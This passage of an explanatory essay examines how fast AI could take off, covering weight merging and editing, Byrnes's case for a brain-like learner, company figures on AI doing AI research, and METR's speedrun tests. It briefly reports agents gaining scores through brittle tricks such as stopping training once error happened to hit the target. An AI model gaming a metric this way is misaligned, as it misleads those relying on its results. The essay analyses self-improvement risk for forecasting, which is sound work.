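where *q*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for word *i* and *p*ᵢ is the student's. If the teacher gives "doctor" 60%, "nurse" 30% and "surgeon" 10%, the student learns from a single example that all three fit, and how well. This makes the student's education much cheaper, but a student that imitates its teacher perfectly only reaches the teacher's level. To get further, it needs something better than the teacher's usual output, such as answers that the teacher found by thinking for a long time.

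Merging could let copies study different subjects at the same time. Suppose ten copies of a model with weights θ₀ each spend a day on one subject and end up with weights θ₁ to θ₁₀. A simple merge adds all the changes to the original:

θ = θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀) + … + (θ₁₀ − θ₀)

If the changes don't interfere with each other, the merged model has learned ten days' worth of material in one. The copies should come from the same original, because networks that start from different random weights usually store similar skills in different places. Even then the changes can interfere, which Zweiger and colleagues think is the likely reason SEAL did worse with 200 passages than with one. Ordinary training already combines corrections from many chips at every step, and the critical batch size limits how much additional corrections improve each step. Merging may shorten an education considerably,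 but a million copies probably can't learn a million times as fast as one.

### Editing the weights directly

A system that understood its own weights completely might write a new skill into them without any training. Researchers can already do this for tiny networks. If they know every step of a procedure, such as sorting a short list, they can calculate weights that carry it out.

In large models, people can edit individual facts. Zweiger and colleagues mention methods that try to locate the weights responsible for a particular fact. In simplified form, part of the model is a table of numbers, *W*, that turns one pattern of activity into another. It turns the pattern **k**, for "the country's capital is", into a pattern that stands for the name of the city. If the government moves to a new city with the pattern **v**, an editor can replace *W* with

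*W*′ = *W* + (**v** − *W***k**)**k**ᵀ / (**k**ᵀ**k**)

Then *W*′**k** = **v**, so the model gives the new answer. But the edit also affects every other pattern that overlaps with **k**. If another pattern of the same length has a 5% overlap, its output shifts by 5% of the intended change. After 1,000 edits like this, the shifts add up to about 1.6 times an intended change (0.05 × √1,000) if they point in random directions. Thousands of edits could therefore do a lot of harm, even if one edit does no noticeable harm.

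Adding an ability is much harder than changing a fact. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, have found patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, and can strengthen or suppress them to change a model's behaviour. They are still far from a full explanation of how a large model reasons, and even that would cover only the abilities the model already has. Before an editor could write superhuman chemistry into the weights, someone would have to learn what a superhuman chemist does in enough detail to turn it into numbers.

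If a system instead tried random edits to its weights and kept the ones that helped, it would be training itself more slowly. Each test would give it only one score for the whole edit, while ordinary training calculates which way to move every weight at once. Direct editing may one day correct specific faults within minutes, but it's unlikely to take a system far beyond human level.

### Byrnes's case for a better learner

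A much more efficient learning algorithm would shorten education, not skip it. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that such an algorithm exists and could lead to a very sudden takeoff. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI than language models, one that learns roughly the way the human brain does, and he doesn't think language models will ever get there.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, made of about 100 million similar units. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random. People used the same brain design to invent farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers have yet to discover.

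Byrnes offers some rough guesses about what would follow:

- Training from random weights would take a thousandth of the computation that companies used for language models in 2022. A single gaming chip would be enough, although he expects researchers to use at least ten data-centre chips.
- Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The *AI 2027* scenario, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their takeoff forecast, assumes millions.
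- The same step would take at most about two years. It might take almost no time, if a single training run passes both points within the same week.

The first guess, a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation, comes to about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten current data-centre chips, each rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need 23 days to perform them. At the average rate of Grok 3's training run, the same computation would take about seven minutes, if the work could be divided finely enough among the chips.

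Byrnes expects so little research to remain because he thinks brain-like AI would be unimpressive until it was nearly finished. Language models quickly reach a useful level by imitating human text, but imitation does little to help them go further. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did. He argues that any problem that could keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from doing anything language models can't already do.

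The system he describes still needs an education. If its training included nothing about cryptocurrency, it would know nothing about the subject. It could then spend a day reading and experimenting, and end up understanding it more deeply than any human expert.

Ryan Greenblatt objected in the comments that weaker versions would come first. He expects someone to automate much of AI research with an inefficient version on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, which would make progress more gradual. Greenblatt added that a simple core doesn't imply quick development. The main ideas behind language models would fit into a 30-page guide, but getting from those ideas to today's models took many years of research.

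Commenters also disagreed about whether evolution implies that a partial copy of the brain's algorithm would be useful. Evolution proceeds in small steps that each have to be useful, which suggests that it would be. But a partial copy may not work at all, just as a finished steam engine copied part by part may not run until the last part is in place.

Greenblatt also questioned how quickly a system would pass through the human range. From AlphaGo Zero's results, he estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one at Go takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. He calls a program strongly superhuman if it is three standard deviations above the best human, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between a player and the average. He expects slower gains from AI systems that match the best people, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase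 in computation. At that rate, going from the level of the best human to strongly superhuman would take about 300 times as much computation (10^(3/1.2) ≈ 316).

Needing 300 times as much training would hardly slow Byrnes's scenario. A team that reached the level of the best humans with ten chips would need about 3,000 to do that much training in the same time, and many companies already have more than that. But if Greenblatt is right about the earlier versions, companies would already be using all their chips for them, and most of the 300-fold increase would have to come from research. The main disagreement is therefore whether the algorithm would already be efficient when it first became useful.

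Whether a new system must repeat its education also depends on how much its method can reuse from existing models. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that AGI could be close even if it requires a new paradigm, because the new paradigm might differ only a little from the present one. It lists the discoveries behind language models, including neural networks in the 1950s, the Transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and longer reasoning in 2024. Developers could add the last two to models that had already finished pretraining, so those models kept what they had learned. The Transformer, however, needed new weights, as would Byrnes's system.

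### A childhood in four days

Byrnes expects training from random weights to adult human level to take a couple of weeks, assuming that the AI learns at least 100 times as fast as a person. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about 105,000 waking hours by age 18 (18 × 365 × 16). To fit them into two weeks, a system would have to go through them about 310 times as fast. The table shows how long the whole childhood would take at other speeds, and what happens if a small part of it can't be sped up.

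| Speed compared with a person | All experience speeded up | 1% of experience at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 44 days | 87 days |
| 1,000 times | 4.4 days | 48 days |
| 10,000 times | 11 hours | 44 days |

A computer can speed up reading, mathematics, programming and life in a simulated world, but it can't speed up a chemical reaction or a conversation with a person. If an education needs even a little experience that can't be sped up, faster chips soon stop helping. One per cent of a childhood, for example, is about 1,050 hours, or six months of full-time work. A hundred copies of the system could collect that much experience in less than half a day and merge what they learned, provided that merging works and no lesson depends on an earlier one.

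An 18-year-old isn't superhuman. If a takeoff starts when the system has the equivalent of 18 years' experience, three more days at 1,000 times human speed add about 12 years. That is long enough to produce a well-trained expert, but probably not a mind far beyond all experts. Byrnes also expects such systems to have more neurons than people, better motivation and the ability to merge what their copies learn. Without advantages like these, running at 1,000 times human speed wouldn't produce a hard takeoff.

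### From one field to another

To go far beyond human level in general, a system would need a learning algorithm that also works outside AI research. We have good reason to expect that the algorithm would transfer to other fields, even though trained networks transfer badly. The weights of a chess network encode patterns such as pins and forks, which don't exist in Go. The procedure that trains the network, by playing, comparing predictions with results and adjusting the weights, is the same for both games and is too short to contain much knowledge of any field.

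Davidson's best example of transfer is the human brain, which evolved for life on the savannah but can also learn string theory, even though evolution never selected for anything like that. AI companies could test for transfer deliberately. Davidson suggests digital tests such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and a complicated government IT system.

But an algorithm that contains no facts about a field can still rely on assumptions about it. Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any coin, but it assumes that the bias never changes. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time for 1,000 tosses, then 30% of the time for the next 100. The rule still gives heads a probability of about 66%, because it counts the old tosses as much as the new ones. Testing the rule only on stable coins would not reveal this problem.

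Digital tasks are also alike in that a program can restart them exactly, repeat them any number of times and make mistakes without breaking anything. An algorithm tuned on thousands of such tasks might depend on these features and do badly in a laboratory or a factory. The brain shows that one algorithm can handle both physical and abstract work. But it is only partial evidence against this worry, because it evolved in the physical world and later proved useful for abstract work, while AI companies would need the reverse. Byrnes points out that a person can get much better at controlling an unfamiliar robot within a few hours. Davidson sensibly wants companies to confirm their methods on a few real jobs, but a three-day takeoff would leave time for very few trials.

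### Which routes could lead to a takeoff in days?

Copying a model, running it faster and improving its scaffold can all take effect within hours. Together they could make a human-level system extremely productive in its first few days, but the gains stop once the copies fill the available chips and changes to the scaffold no longer improve the results. Further training and merging can keep improving the model for longer, provided there are new material and reliable checks. They may add a single skill within hours, but nobody has used them to take a model from human level to far beyond it.

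A takeoff in days would therefore probably need a much better learning algorithm. The new system would still go through an education, but a very short one, and its copies would inherit what it learned. Nearly all the lessons would have to be in digital form, and the training would have to work at full scale with few failed attempts.

The length of the takeoff also depends on who discovers the algorithm. If human-level AI systems discover it, the takeoff has already begun, and the months they spend searching count towards its length. If people discover it before any AI has reached human level, the takeoff begins partway through the training run and might end within the same run. This is the sudden version of Byrnes's scenario, and it requires no self-improvement.

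## How strong is the loop from AI to better AI so far?

AI systems' share of AI research has grown quickly since early 2025. That share is one factor in whether people or AI systems would find a much better learning algorithm first. But most of the figures on it come from the companies that build the systems, and many measure how much the systems produce rather than how much better the next model becomes.

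### Code, research and capability

An AI company can write far more code without doing research much faster. Suppose researchers spend four weeks of a ten-week project writing code, three running experiments, and three choosing experiments and checking results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project still takes six and a half weeks, so research is only about 1.5 times as fast. The parts that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole project can go, which engineers call Amdahl's law.

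Faster research speeds up model improvement by a smaller factor, because models also improve when companies train them on more chips. If better methods and more chips each contribute half of the improvement, and the supply of chips grows as before, research at 1.5 times the speed makes models improve about 1.25 times as fast. On these assumptions, the eightfold gain in coding makes capability grow about 25% faster, or less if ideas get harder to find.

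### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most figures, and most of those in the table come from its *When AI builds itself*. The last row comes from an index that the company introduced in September 2026, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. Claude is Anthropic's family of language models.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 | Company records |
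| Code per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in spring 2026 | Company records |
| Output compared with working without AI | No figure | 4 times as much in March 2026 | Median guess of 130 employees |
| Speed-up on a training-code task | 3-fold in May 2025 | 52-fold in April 2026 | Timed runs |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 | Ratings by Claude |

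Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it thinks the employees' guess is also somewhat too high. In the training-code task, a model gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster without failing any correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so a 52-fold speed-up on this task doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast.

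Anthropic also tested research judgement. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed its models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so a company that always followed the model would avoid some unproductive paths but also spoil many good decisions.

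In the September index, Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any of the research measured. If the 26% that it leads took no time, and nothing else changed, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also collaborates on most of the rest. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that Claude agents searched internal messages and documents for about 15,000 research activities, investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and rated the AI's contribution. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its employees, so independent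 checks may follow.

A further Anthropic study, from October 2026, suggests that human attention now limits the loop. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for people. In some teams, reading everything that Claude produces in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). The study can't isolate the effect of AI, because it wasn't an experiment and the company was growing and reorganising at the same time. Still, if agents didn't have to wait for people, their sessions might take only a fifth as long. Full automation could therefore bring each company a sudden, one-time increase in speed.

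OpenAI reports similar progress in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), saying it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities, and OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

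Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. That evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### What AI agents added to a public contest

One of the best independent tests of this loop uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy on eight chips as quickly as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026. Over that period, the record training time fell from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up.

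People found nearly all of these improvements. Four of the official records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and an earlier note by METR (2026) describes the agents' contributions as relatively shallow. The same note traces a 6.7-fold speed-up to ideas that contributors imported, a further 3.0-fold to ideas they adapted, and 1.6-fold to ideas they invented. Early on, when most ideas were imports, each 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour. Later the cost rose to roughly $2,500, or about 16 hours of work, and stayed surprisingly stable while the training time halved.

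METR then had six AI models continue from the 78th record, a run of about 86 seconds. Each had up to five days and $10,000 to spend on its own computation and on experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation. The two best models were Claude Opus 4.8, with an improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5, with about 1%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 of labour would have produced an improvement of about 4%.

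Some of these small gains came from brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the measured error happened to reach the target. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he particularly liked GPT-5.5's new way of loading data.

METR summarises each model's ability by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8, but it falls to $120 if people need $1,000 to make a 1% improvement, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because their costs include experiments, while the human costs cover only labour. Agents working with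 people might also achieve more than either could alone.

These results look very different from the 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test, although both tasks involve training a small model faster. The models were different, but the starting points probably matter more. By METR's estimate, people had put about 1,650 hours into the speedrun by April 2026, so few easy improvements remained. A leading AI company's training methods are probably more like the speedrun, because skilled people have already spent years improving them.

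Newer models do better on a related track, which counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models, starting from a method that needed 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reduced this to 2,726 in about nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600, while Opus 4.8 closed only 39%. The agents had no internet access, but they may have seen some of the solutions in training, a problem METR found when it started its own runs from an older record. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. The progress between models is impressive, but catching up with a human record is easier than breaking it, so these results don't yet show that agents can lead the field.

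### Picking the low apples first

Tom Cunningham of METR and his colleague Manish Shetty have a simple explanation for why agents can be very productive at first and then get stuck. In Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, possible improvements are apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly but reaches only the lowest ones, while people pick slowly and can reach them all. The share of apples left on the tree is

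λ · *e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ) · *e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and picks them ten times as fast as people do for the same money (*r*ₐ = 1 and *r*ₕ = 0.1). The table shows how much of the tree the agent and people would each pick alone.

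| Amount spent | Picked by the agent | Picked by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% |
| 5 | 30% | 39% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% |

The agent is ahead until each side has spent about 3.4, the agent's expenditure horizon. Running it a second time then achieves almost nothing. A new model with a longer reach finds another batch of improvements and gets stuck again, so AI produces a series of jumps instead of a permanently faster pace. Progress may still look smooth from outside because companies release new models so often.

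The jumps can sustain themselves if the agents use the apples to build a taller agent and each gain in reach leads to a larger one. If 10 centimetres of extra reach let the next agent gain another 12, and this ratio holds, progress accelerates. If the next agent gains only 8, and that ratio holds, the gains shrink and never total more than 50 centimetres. Whether progress accelerates depends on how many useful improvements lie just beyond the current agent's reach.

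Nobody knows that number. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from sudden insights, and that Claude now does this kind of work well. Imported ideas contributed a lot to the speedrun, which supports this view. But one of the contest's deepest inventions, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21% in one step, and several companies have since used it for models with hundreds of billions of weights. Agents have not yet found anything comparable in the contest. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of how far agents could reach in March 2026 are also loose, since their essay mentions both a week and a month of professional work.

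### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as a whole. They break it into links and ask how strongly each responds to the one before. Economists call this response an elasticity. If a 1% increase in one quantity raises another by 2%, the elasticity is 2. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, and when several loops affect the same quantity, their strengths add.

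The basic version adds the loop through AI's capability to the effect that past discoveries have on new ones in Jones's growth model. Progress accelerates without extra people or chips if

(effect of past discoveries) + (effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability) > 1

If the first effect is 0.2, because ideas are getting harder to find, the second would have to exceed 0.8. If a 1% gain in software made AI 2% more capable, each 1% gain in capability would then have to speed up discovery by more than 0.4%.

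To put numbers into the condition, the economists rearrange it and measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the returns to software research at 1 and estimate that making software *e* (about 2.7) times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the index. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

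Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's researchers now produce four times as much, as they guessed, each point has added about 9% to their output (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. In this model, progress wouldn't keep accelerating with a loop of that strength, but software progress would eventually be more than twice as fast as it would be without feedback.

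The 9% is probably too high as an average, since the employees likely overestimated their gains and labour is only one part of research effort. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. For example, if the first eight points made researchers only 1.2 times as productive and the last eight produced the rest of the gain, each recent point added about 16%, slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be growing. Their estimate is therefore weak evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over the whole period, and it is of little use for predicting the effect of the next model.

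Even a self-sustaining loop may not last or spread. If AI can improve only some parts of the software, the parts it can't improve will end the acceleration, as Amdahl's law describes. AI could also become much better at problems with quick, clear answers, including AI research itself, while improving too slowly at other work for a general takeoff. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out a slower loop through the economy, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data.

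In a later note, two of the authors, who work at METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any of the bottlenecks is overwhelming, and they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### Has capability grown faster?

If the loop were already strong, models should be improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That change came before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, so agents can't have caused it. The pace has since been steady. Epoch AI's data show a rise of about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, while Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

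The steady trend in the index may not rule out a moderate speed-up in software progress from AI, though a tenfold one would be obvious. By the economists' estimate of 6.5 points, a rise of 14 points a year means that the product of software efficiency and training compute grows about 8.6-fold a year (*e*^(14/6.5)). Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which leaves roughly a doubling for software, or about 4 of the 14 points. If AI made software progress twice as fast, the index would rise by about 18 points a year instead of 14, a difference that could be hard to see. This calculation is rough because companies have published little about their training runs since 2024.

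Progress does show acceleration by another measure, the length of tasks AI can complete reliably. Anthropic reports that this length now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. METR, which runs these tests, can barely measure the latest models with its current tasks. The two trends are compatible, because the same gain in index points may correspond to ever larger gains in task length. But neither trend separates the effect of AI doing research from the effect of more chips and more human researchers.

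### Forecasts of speed

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level are often mistaken for forecasts of how fast it will improve afterwards. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor without help, and Vlădescu reports that he has since named 2027 as more likely. On either date, the successor could still take a year to build. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) describes a paper by more than 20 researchers which mentions tentative extrapolations that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations don't estimate how quickly superintelligence would follow.

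Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast is one of the faster ones, with a median of about a year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden also lean towards fast progress, giving a 60% chance that more than three years of progress will fit into one. Respondents to an August 2025 METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, were more sceptical. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave it an 8% chance.

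The gap between 60% and 8% exaggerates the disagreement. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI has already automated AI research, while the people in the survey also had to consider whether that would happen in time. Someone who gives full automation by 2029 a 25% chance, and a threefold acceleration after that a 60% chance, would put the chance of both at 15%, between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts. All these forecasts predate the rise in AI-led research that Anthropic reported for 2026.
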